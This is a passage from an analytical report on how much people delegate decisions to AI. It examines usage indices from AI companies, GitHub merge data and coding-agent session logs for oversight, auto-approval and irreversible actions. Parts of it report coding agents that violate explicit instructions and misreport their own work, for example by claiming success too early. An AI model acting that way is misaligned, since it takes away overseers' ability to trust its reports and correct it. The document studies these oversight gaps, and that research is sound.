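Agent and human pull requests differ most clearly in who merges them. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. They warn that this may limit independent oversight, especially if an agent both writes and merges a change. In most cases, though, the submitter was probably a person, because Codex works under the developer's login and GitHub's own agent can't merge. Typically, a developer probably asked an agent for a change, submitted the result under her own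 name and merged it herself.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests combining human and AI work had no outside review or comment. When the work was from an AI alone, only 1.3% of pull requests closed without a comment or review from the project's contributors. Maintainers seem to have looked at what bots sent them, but assumed that colleagues who submitted AI-written code had already checked it.

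That assumption matters for delegation because a programmer who merges an agent's change without a reviewer may never have read it, whereas someone who writes a change by hand knows what is in it. So even if human and agent code are reviewed at the same rate, people can still be checking less of the agent code overall. The record on GitHub looks the same whether the programmer read the change or only saw that the tests passed.

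## Usage indices from AI companies

GitHub's records begin when someone submits a change. AI companies also have the earlier exchange in which a person asked for the work and perhaps corrected it. For most office and personal uses, these companies may have the only record. In 2025 several of them published statistics drawn from these exchanges. The best known come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how closely they work with it.

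The index's September 2025 report included two findings that seemed to show people handing over decisions. Automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and 77% of the business traffic in the sample showed automation, which the report described as "especially full task delegation". Their meaning depends on how Anthropic sorts conversations.

### How the index works

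Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the method for the first report. It has five steps:

1. Anthropic drew a random sample of a million conversations from one week in December 2024. They came from the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, so the sample left out business customers.
2. Claude itself read each conversation and judged whether it was relevant to the tasks of any occupation.
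3. Claude matched each relevant conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job. The full list of nearly 20,000 tasks is too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree. Claude chose first among 12 broad groups, then among narrower ones, and finally picked a single task.
4. Claude also assigned each conversation one of five interaction patterns.
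5. The system added up the labels and dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts. Researchers worked with these totals, which protects users' privacy but also means that nobody read most of the conversations.

A conversation can match an occupation's tasks even if the user doesn't work in that occupation. A request for a week of low-salt dinners, for example, may count as a dietitian's task. By November 2025, Anthropic had begun to classify conversations by purpose, and only 46% of those on Claude.ai were for work. Another 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework.

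The five patterns are the basis of the figures on automation and augmentation. Two of them count as automation:

- Directive: The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion, as when someone asks it to put a technical document into a standard format.
- Feedback loop: The user reports what happened when they tried the result. Someone pastes in a program's error message, tries Claude's fix and returns with the next error.

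The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: The user and Claude refine a piece of work together. Someone asks for a marketing plan, likes the draft and asks for more concrete targets.
- Learning: The user wants an explanation, for instance of how neural networks work.
- Validation: The user has done the work and wants it checked, such as a database query that is meant to find duplicate customers.

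To test the labels, human reviewers checked 150 conversations and agreed with Claude's choice of pattern in 90.7% of them. Users had sent feedback on these conversations, so the sample may not have been typical. An error rate of about 9% is small enough for the index to detect a large shift in how people use Claude, but differences of only a couple of points between groups are less certain.

The difference between automation and augmentation is also slight in some cases. In a report on usage in the spring of 2026, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone. This is very similar to the marketing plan, but the email counts as automation and the marketing plan as augmentation. The classification also affects Anthropic's measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI, in which automated use gets full weight and augmented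 use gets half.

### Automation took the lead, then lost it

| Claude.ai conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

(Later reports give the first row as 56% and 41%. The remainder is conversations that fit none of the five patterns, which the first report seems to have left out of the total.)

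The jump in directive use between the first two rows got the most attention. Anthropic (2025), in its summary of the August data, took it to suggest that AI's responsibility and users' trust were increasing rapidly. The full report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), also mentions better models and a changing user base as possible causes.

Better models could have raised the directive share even if people worked just as carefully as before. Between the first report and August, the share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggest that models had become reliable enough for users to spend less time fixing problems. A programmer who needed three rounds of comments to get a correct function from an older model might get one from a newer model on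 the first try. Her conversation would then count as directive rather than task iteration, even if she checked the code just as closely.

Anthropic had also changed the model that classified the conversations, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous report to Sonnet 4 in the August one. To see whether this mattered, Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through Sonnet 3.7 as well. Directive use had still risen significantly across a wide range of occupations, so the rise was probably real. But Sonnet 3.7 classified 45% of conversations as automation, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4. If about 4% of conversations again fit neither group, augmentation would have been at about 51%, still higher than automation. Whether automation had "overtaken" augmentation therefore probably depended on which model classified the conversations.

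By November 2025, augmentation was ahead. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that directive use had dropped seven points by then, across many kinds of work. It suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend toward automation, which the August figures had overstated.

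The evidence for that trend is fairly weak. Automation rose four points in about a year, from 41% to 45%, but two models classifying the same August conversations also differed by four points. The November report used a third model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic correctly says that such changes tend to have modest effects, but the trend is also modest. Directive use rose five points over the same period, which is only slightly better evidence.

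Augmentation on Claude.ai changed little in the next report, at 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But by then the series covered a different mix of work. Anthropic (2026) explained in March that coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which is sampled separately. People willing to hand a whole job to an agent had less reason to do it in a chat window, so collaboration could hold steady on Claude.ai while people delegated more tasks overall. The move to Claude Code can't fully explain the November reversal, which affected many kinds of work, but it makes Claude.ai alone a poor guide to total delegation after 2025.

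In its March report, Anthropic also found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated more and were less likely to use it in a directive way than newer users. This is the opposite of what we would expect if directive use grew as people learned to trust Claude, and Anthropic noted that it went against its own earlier hypothesis. The comparison is between different people and leaves out anyone who tried Claude, disliked it and left, so it doesn't show how any one person's habits changed. Still, it's some evidence against the simple idea that experience leads people to stop supervising.

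### "Full task delegation" in business traffic

The 77% figure comes from another source, the application programming interface (API) that companies' own software uses to send requests to Claude. A shop might use it to sort incoming emails, or a software company to build a chatbot. Appel and colleagues sampled a million API records from August 2025 and classified 77% as automation, mostly directive, and 12% as augmentation.

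Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". This misreads Anthropic's 77% figure, which is a share of traffic, since each record in the sample is one prompt and one response. Suppose ten companies send 1,000 requests in total. One runs an email sorter that sends 770 directive requests, and staff at the other nine send 230 requests to revise drafts with Claude. Then 77% of the traffic is automated, but only one company in ten is automating anything. Anthropic's report doesn't give the share of companies, which could also be higher than 77%, since every company might send some directive requests.

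Anthropic's wording made the mistake easier to make. The report at one point describes the result as "77% of business uses" and concludes that enterprises use Claude "to delegate tasks, rather than as a collaborative tool". The sample came from customers who made up roughly half of API usage, so the 77% is not a share of all API traffic.

The form of the data also pushes the figure up. API requests arrive one at a time, and Anthropic has no metadata that links one to the next. If a person has a ten-message discussion with a chatbot that another company built on Claude, the sample might include only one message from the middle and its reply. The classifier could easily label that pair as a task handed over and completed, whereas on Claude.ai it would have had the whole conversation. Some API requests do involve no person, such as when software sends Claude an invoice for data entry. In either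 case, the lack of dialogue is partly a result of using the API.

The November 2025 data give a more direct reason to doubt that automation means delegating decisions. Anthropic had added a measure of AI autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making users leave to Claude. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user says nothing more, but it leaves few decisions to the model. About three-quarters of API traffic was still automated, compared with less than half on Claude.ai, yet Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Their tasks were also longer. Claude estimated that a person working alone would need 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task and 1.7 hours for the average API task. Companies seem to have automated a large volume of fairly small, well-specified jobs.

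By February 2026 automation in the API data had fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. The traffic had also changed, because Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sample. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, each with its own label, so one instruction from a programmer could produce dozens of records. The balance of automation and augmentation in those records is probably a poor measure of how much the programmer delegated. Given these changes, the fall doesn't show that companies were taking back control.

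The API figure may still be cause for concern. Appel and colleagues write that in this kind of use the output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems". Where that is literally true, the company has delegated whatever decision the output contains. The automation share doesn't show how often this happens or what those decisions are about.

### A script and a loan

The index would count these two directive requests alike because each consists of one request and one answer. In the first, a man asks for a short script that renames his holiday photos by date, runs it once and deletes it. In the second, a lender's software sends Claude an applicant's income, debts and payment history, with an instruction to answer only "approve" or "decline".

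A loan officer might read the file and use Claude's answer to the loan request as a second opinion, or the lender's software might send the applicant a rejection letter by itself.

| Request | Pattern in the index | Who could check the answer | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script to rename photos | Directive | The user | He renames them again |
| Loan verdict, officer reads the file | Directive | The officer | The officer can overrule it |
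| Loan verdict, letter goes out automatically | Directive | Nobody | An applicant is refused a loan |

Only the last row is decision delegation, and it differs from the row above in what happens after Claude answers. Handa and colleagues acknowledged in the first paper that they could not observe whether users copied an answer as it stood, checked it against other sources or only took inspiration from it. They thought the true share of augmentation might be higher if users' later edits were counted. That is reasonable for a draft email, but less obviously right for software that passes answers straight on.

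Conversations classed as augmentation can also involve delegation. A manager might spend ten messages discussing with Claude which of two employees to dismiss, then do what it recommends without further thought. The index would probably count this as task iteration. A question about how much of a medicine is safe to take would count as learning, even if the person then takes that much. Both people may have let the model's answer settle a consequential decision.

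The task labels give a rough idea of the stakes. In the August 2025 API sample, 1.9% of the traffic went to processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. That group would include a tool that ranks job applicants, and might include one that standardizes the dates in their résumés. In February 2026 Anthropic found that the share of API traffic for automated trading and market operations had at least doubled in three months. This traffic included monitoring positions and proposing specific investments. The index doesn't show who, if anyone, approved the proposals that became trades.

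Could the autonomy measure fill the gap? It's closer to the question than automation is. In the spring 2026 report, Anthropic rates autonomy from 1 to 5 and finds it lowest for calculations and translations and highest for things like apps, games and presentations, where many different results would satisfy the request. It was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an agent for general office work. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. (Anthropic's separate studies of agent sessions look more closely at who steers them.)

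This is good evidence that agent use is associated with more task delegation, even for work other than coding. But the rating doesn't capture the stakes. A loan decision has only two possible outcomes, yet it can matter more than the thousands of choices involved in making a video game. An index of delegated decisions would need to record at least whether a person reviewed the output and whether anyone could undo the result. For most uses, the company that runs the model never receives that information.

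### What people asked of ChatGPT

OpenAI's data give a different picture, partly because its researchers asked a different question. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had automated classifiers label a sample of over a million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They sorted messages by what the user wanted:

- Asking: The user wants information or advice, such as which of two phones to buy.
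- Doing: The user wants ChatGPT to produce something they can use elsewhere, such as an email or some code.
- Expressing: The user wants neither, for instance when they say hello or describe how their day went.

About 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Asking grew faster than doing over the year the study covers, and by the end of that year more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Doing was more common in work-related messages, at about 56%, and most of it was writing. But about two-thirds of all writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, such as editing or translating it, which is fairly clearly task assistance.

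Directive use was rising on Claude.ai while the share of requests for finished output was falling on ChatGPT. These results are compatible, because programming was a small part of ChatGPT use but more than a third of Claude use, and because the companies classified use differently. OpenAI's "doing" category is based on what a person wanted, while Anthropic's "automation" category is based on how the conversation went. For example, a request to draft a letter and a second request to shorten it would both be "doing" in OpenAI's scheme, but Anthropic's would most likely classify the exchange as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

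ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, so its data are better evidence about the general public. They don't support the idea that most people were handing whole jobs to AI in mid-2025. They are less clear about whether people were delegating decisions. Chatterji and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT's value lies in decision support, or helping people choose. A person who asks for advice formally keeps the decision, but whether they keep it in practice depends on what they do with the answer. Advice may well be the easiest kind of output to accept without checking, since there is nothing to run or test.

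### An agent in the browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, studied the use of an agent rather than a chatbot. The agent is part of its Comet browser and can click through websites, fill in forms and act in services such as email. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, published in December 2025, Yang, Yonack and colleagues analyzed hundreds of millions of anonymized interactions to study who used the agent. They also sorted requests into topics, subtopics and 90 tasks to study what people used it for.

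People mostly used the agent for ordinary tasks. Two topics, "productivity and workflow" and "learning and research", made up 57% of the requests in which the agent took action. The two largest subtopics, online courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%. The ten most common tasks covered 55% of requests. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% were professional and 16% were educational. Adoption was higher in richer and better-educated countries and among people in digital or knowledge-intensive work. People who got access to Comet early used the agent more. The data cover Perplexity's early users, so the shares may not hold for people who came to such tools later.

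Of the three datasets, this one comes closest to showing delegation in the sense of acting on someone's behalf, because the agent could change something outside the conversation. But the topic shares don't show how often a person confirmed an action before it took effect. They also don't separate a shopping request that ended in a list of kettles from one that ended in a purchase, or summarizing a course reading from answering the quiz for the student.

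## Logs of agent sessions: who decides and who checks

Logs of coding agents show more about who checks an agent's actions than Perplexity's topic shares, which don't show whether anyone confirmed an action before the browser agent took it. The logs record what a person asked for, what the agent did and when the person stepped in, so researchers can measure how long the agent worked alone and, with more difficulty, determine who made which choices. In 2026 Anthropic published two large studies of such logs from the fall of 2025 to the following spring, one mainly about supervision and the other about decisions.

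### How long agents worked alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses the length of a turn as a rough measure of independence in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly all percentiles below the 99th were about as stable.

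Anthropic's lead finding was an increase in the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline. Newcomers may have changed the mix of sessions, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have come back from the holidays with more tightly defined work tasks. If the second explanation is right, hobby projects probably account for part of the January peak.

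So the typical turn did not get longer between October and January. The change was in a very small share of turns, which could come from fairly few heavy users.

Two outside sources give similar results for 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

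| Source | Whose Claude Code turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, late 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Client companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

(Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, so its median is the lowest value it could have found.)

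A long turn is weak evidence that anyone delegated many decisions. Jellyfish Research examined a small sample of its longest runs and found agents that had spent most of the time waiting for an automated build to finish or for the next scheduled check, in one case for more than three hours. An agent can make far more choices in two minutes of active work. Turn length also doesn't show whether the developer was watching, since someone might watch all of a 45-minute turn and none of a 45-second one.

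### Did approval give way to monitoring?

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. On its own, this increase looks like people giving up control.

But interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users oversee Claude. Beginners approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not necessarily approving every action.

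If Anthropic is right about the rise in auto-approval, experienced users were delegating larger tasks but still checking them. But if the users who turned off approvals had also stopped paying attention, some of them were delegating decisions.

The two trends don't answer this question, because they are averages over all experienced users, and the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced users have auto-approval on for 40% of their turns and interrupt 5% of those, the same rate as beginners. If they interrupt 11.7% of the remaining turns, their overall rate is (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 11.7), or about 9%. Both of Anthropic's curves would then rise even though the users who switched off approvals were watching no more closely than beginners. Ruling this out would require the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

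The "experienced" users in the auto-approval data were very heavy users. The data come from people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Some of these users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic notes that part of the increase may just come from people changing a default they didn't like. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

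Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns.

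#### Corrections after the turn

Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out objections that people make after Claude stops. Baumann and colleagues measured both interruptions and later objections in Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did one or the other on about half of all prompts.

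Developers' frequent objections are the best evidence in these logs that people kept checking, since a developer who objects to nearly half of the results must be looking at them. The objections also suggest that people did most of their supervising between turns, which is more plausible than constant watching because a typical turn lasts less than a minute.

This kind of checking can miss security flaws. In the same data, 41% of sessions were what the researchers call "vibe coding", in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed. That share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, yet an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits that people had written themselves. The projects may differ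 in other ways, and not all of a scanner's warnings are real flaws. Still, a security flaw is harder for users to notice than a broken button, because a form that lets an attacker read the database can look normal.

Users also kept more of the agent's lines when vibe coding (65%) than when they wrote some of the code themselves (56%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the agent's code was better or that users checked it less. Pull requests that maintainers merged unchanged are ambiguous in the same way.

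The two studies disagree on how often the agent returned a decision to the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Part of the gap may come from how the studies defined asking. SWE-chat's example is Claude Code's built-in tool for asking the user questions. If the researchers counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary text. The users also differ, so it's hard to tell which rate is more typical.

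SWE-chat has its own biases. Its contributors are early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. Sessions that someone abandoned without committing anything are usually missing from the dataset. Language models assigned the pushback labels.

#### What people were watching

Someone who supervises by reading results depends on the agent to describe its work correctly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for breakdowns in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. More than a quarter of the sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies' data partly overlap. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and a second pass removed those without good evidence in the log, leaving 16,118 episodes.

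In 38% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. (An episode could have more than one label.) As agents improved, breakdowns became less common overall, but these two kinds, which make supervision harder, made up a growing share.

About 90% of the episodes in the study made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible harm. That figure is reassuring, but it has two weaknesses. The model that judged severity matched the human experts' labels in only 64% of test cases. More importantly, the study included only episodes with a visible objection, so it has no record of the mistakes that nobody noticed, which matter most for decision delegation.

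Only 9% of episodes, about 1,500, had a visible resolution. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of these resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. This suggests that agents seldom fixed such problems unprompted, but in most cases the log doesn't show whether or how the problem ended.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That fits Anthropic's account. But the researchers found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other kinds of oversight. They tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents had done.

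Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss an action such as reading a file of passwords, which may leave no trace in the code. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people seem more likely to overstate their care than to understate it.

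Other studies also describe supervision as partial. Participants in the user study *From Watching to Steering* (2026) typically started from an overview and opened the details of particular steps rather than following everything the agent did, and some mostly cared about the outcome. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers at times treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but also that they set limits beforehand and planned with the agent, which the interruption rate doesn't capture. Close watching also gets harder with several agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure that more than 60% of Codex users now run two or more tasks at once at some point in the day.

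Anthropic is probably right that experienced users kept supervising, but the logs are more consistent with users checking results and objecting than with continuous monitoring. Checking afterward may be enough for code on a developer's own machine, where she can undo a bad edit, but not for a command that deletes a customer database, which may finish before she has read it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

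Claude Code is a single product used mostly for programming, so Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API to get a broader view of how often agents take such actions. Claude read the context of each call and judged how risky the call was, how independently the agent was acting, and whether a person was involved.

By these ratings, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

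The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample, which covers only part of the traffic. The share of jobs that include an irreversible call is higher. If an agent makes 50 calls in a job and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs (1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33%) would include at least one. In reality, such calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agent. A coding agent might edit files all day without making one, while an agent that answers customers makes one every time it sends a reply. The average mostly describes coding agents, because software engineering made up almost half of the calls and agents that take many small steps count for more in the sample.

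Not every irreversible action is a consequential decision, of course. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, but little depends on it.

Anthropic treats its percentages for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which labeled the calls, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. When Claude found no person involved, Anthropic's check showed that it was nearly always right. At least 27% of calls, or about 270,000, therefore had no visible person in the loop.

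In the logs of Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that can run continuously, reminders and scheduled wake-up messages from the harness carry the same "user" label as messages a person wrote. *TraceDance* (2026) separated the two and found that people had written about 75% of the messages with that label in the Claude Code sessions but only 31% in the OpenClaw sessions. Counting all "user" messages would have made OpenClaw look much more closely supervised than it was.

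The logs may also overstate how often agents act without human review because, as with the loan verdicts, Anthropic can't see what happens after Claude answers. An agent that appears to act alone may be writing into a queue that an employee reviews each morning. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests rather than real operations.

The most useful number for judging whether people delegated decisions would be the share of calls that were irreversible and had no person in the loop. The published totals, 27% of calls with no person in the loop and 0.8% irreversible, don't determine that share. Anywhere from none to all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions could have happened without a person.

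Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder work. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. The lower involvement is what we would expect if people delegated whole tasks, but it also means that the tasks requiring the most choices had the least visible supervision.

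Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings on scales from 1 to 10:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Show patient medical records to a user who asks | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The second row resembles the payment bug when the agent releases its own fix, although its mid-scale autonomy rating suggests that people were often directing the agent. The third comes closest to delegating a decision, since a trade takes effect at once and costs money if it is wrong. Claude rated it only slightly riskier than a meeting reminder, perhaps because the sums were small or the trading looked simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether any of these trades took place, and it treats the ratings as a way to compare actions. Few of the groups had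 both high risk and high autonomy.

### Planning decisions and execution decisions

Whether people were delegating decisions depends on who made the choices as well as who supervised the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, comes closest to counting those choices. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

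A model read each session's transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each one as planning, such as the choice of approach, or execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

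Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the shares match the averages exactly.

| | Total | Made by the user | Made by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Execution decisions | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| All decisions | 50 | 15 (30%) | 35 (70%) |

In this session, Claude made 70% of all the decisions, but the user made 70% of the planning decisions. The two figures give opposite impressions of how much control the user had. Claude's share of all decisions is much less meaningful because it depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. That share would be 55% if the classifier had listed only 10 execution decisions and 75% if it had listed 100, although the user's control would be the same in every case.

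Amodei had forecast that people would still decide the overall design. The June study suggests that interactive users of Claude Code roughly did so, and it supports task delegation as the best description of typical use. Claude still made about three in ten of the planning decisions, so users were leaving part of the goal or approach to it.

SWE-chat has some evidence that users cared most about the plan. Claude Code has a mode in which it works out a plan before changing anything and calls a particular tool when the plan is ready. That tool accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but almost 15% of the last calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often step in just as the agent is about to carry out the plan. That is an efficient time to check, since a bad plan is easy to reject before the agent has acted on it.

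Sometimes the important decision is about execution, however. In the payment example, the choice to give each purchase a unique identifier was a planning decision, because it set the approach. What to build the identifier from was an execution decision, and an error there caused the shop to treat two separate purchases as one. A developer could have made every planning decision in that session and still left the agent to make the one that led to this error. The study doesn't weight decisions by what was at stake.

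It is also hard to attribute a decision that the user and Claude make together. In the February study, Claude's most common reason for stopping (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. If the user picks the one Claude recommends, a classifier could reasonably credit the user with the decision. But the transcript would look the same whether the user thought carefully and agreed or always took the recommended option without reading the others, and in the second case the user has only approved Claude's plans.

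#### How much work followed each instruction

The June study has a second measure of delegation, which relies less on interpretation. A typical session had about four rounds, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, occasionally more than 100. The ratio is similar in TraceDance's logs, where an average Claude Code session had 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 human-written messages, or about nine calls per message.

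Claude took more actions between prompts when it had more say over the plan. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Sessions in which Claude did most of the planning are closer to delegating decisions than the averages suggest, though someone may still have checked the result.

People with more expertise in the subject got more work from each prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, and sessions rated novice had about five actions per prompt, compared with 12 for those rated expert. Expertise here means understanding the problem, so an accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce. Expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic's strictest measure counts a session as a success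 only if Claude judged that the user got what they wanted and the log contains firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. On that measure, 15% of novice sessions with a clear goal succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher.

This is mildly encouraging, because the people who handed over the most work at a time seem to have been those best able to judge it. Daniotti and colleagues, by contrast, had found that AI wrote the largest share of code for newcomers to GitHub. But the finding is partly circular, because the model's ratings of users' expertise took into account what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. So the study can't show independently that experts checked more.

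The work also moved closer to systems in use. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in deployment is usually harder to undo than a mistake in a draft. The 70% and 20% figures are averages over the seven months, so they don't show whether the division of decisions changed along with the work.

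#### What the study leaves out

Both of Anthropic's studies cover one provider and rely on its own models as judges. For the June study, Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed, and found high agreement. But such records can't easily confirm that the user, rather than Claude, chose the approach. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, though that is a low threshold. Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

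The study's most important omission is non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts Claude and no one is there to answer questions. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. In these sessions, a person may have written the instructions weeks earlier, and the agent makes all later choices. Including such sessions would probably have lowered the users' share of both kinds of decision. That wouldn't necessarily mean people were delegating decisions, since Stripe's minions also work alone and people review their code before it merges. But the 70% and 20% figures come from sessions with a person present, where we would expect people to decide the most.

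The logs of other coding agents also suggest that Claude Code users sent relatively many messages. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues collected, users sent a median of five messages per session to Claude Code and one to Codex. This means that in at least half of the 517 Codex sessions, the user gave one instruction and never replied. Any checking those users did took place outside the session.

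### The "deployment overhang"

In the February study, Anthropic argued that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "significant deployment overhang". It gave two main reasons. The longest turns grew smoothly through several model releases, whereas better models should have lengthened them in jumps. And among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

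If the claim is right, it counts against treating AI progress as evidence of delegation, because capabilities could have risen steeply in 2025 while people kept most of the control they had before. The claim also implies that delegation could increase quickly without a new model, if people changed their habits or a company changed a default.

The evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. A smooth rise could come from steady improvements to Claude Code itself, or from people moving gradually to each new model. Jellyfish Research did see something like a jump, with the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 spiking above 150 minutes soon after the release, then settling near 90 minutes, within the range for the previous model. Even without an overhang, we would expect the internal figures to show fewer interventions and more success if the models had improved and staff had adjusted to them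 promptly.

Anthropic also compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with an estimate from the research organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the gap between them means little because METR's figure is how long a person would need, while turn length is how long Claude ran. If Claude did a five-hour task in 30 minutes, the user would have drawn on the full capability that METR measured, but the turn would have lasted only 30 minutes.

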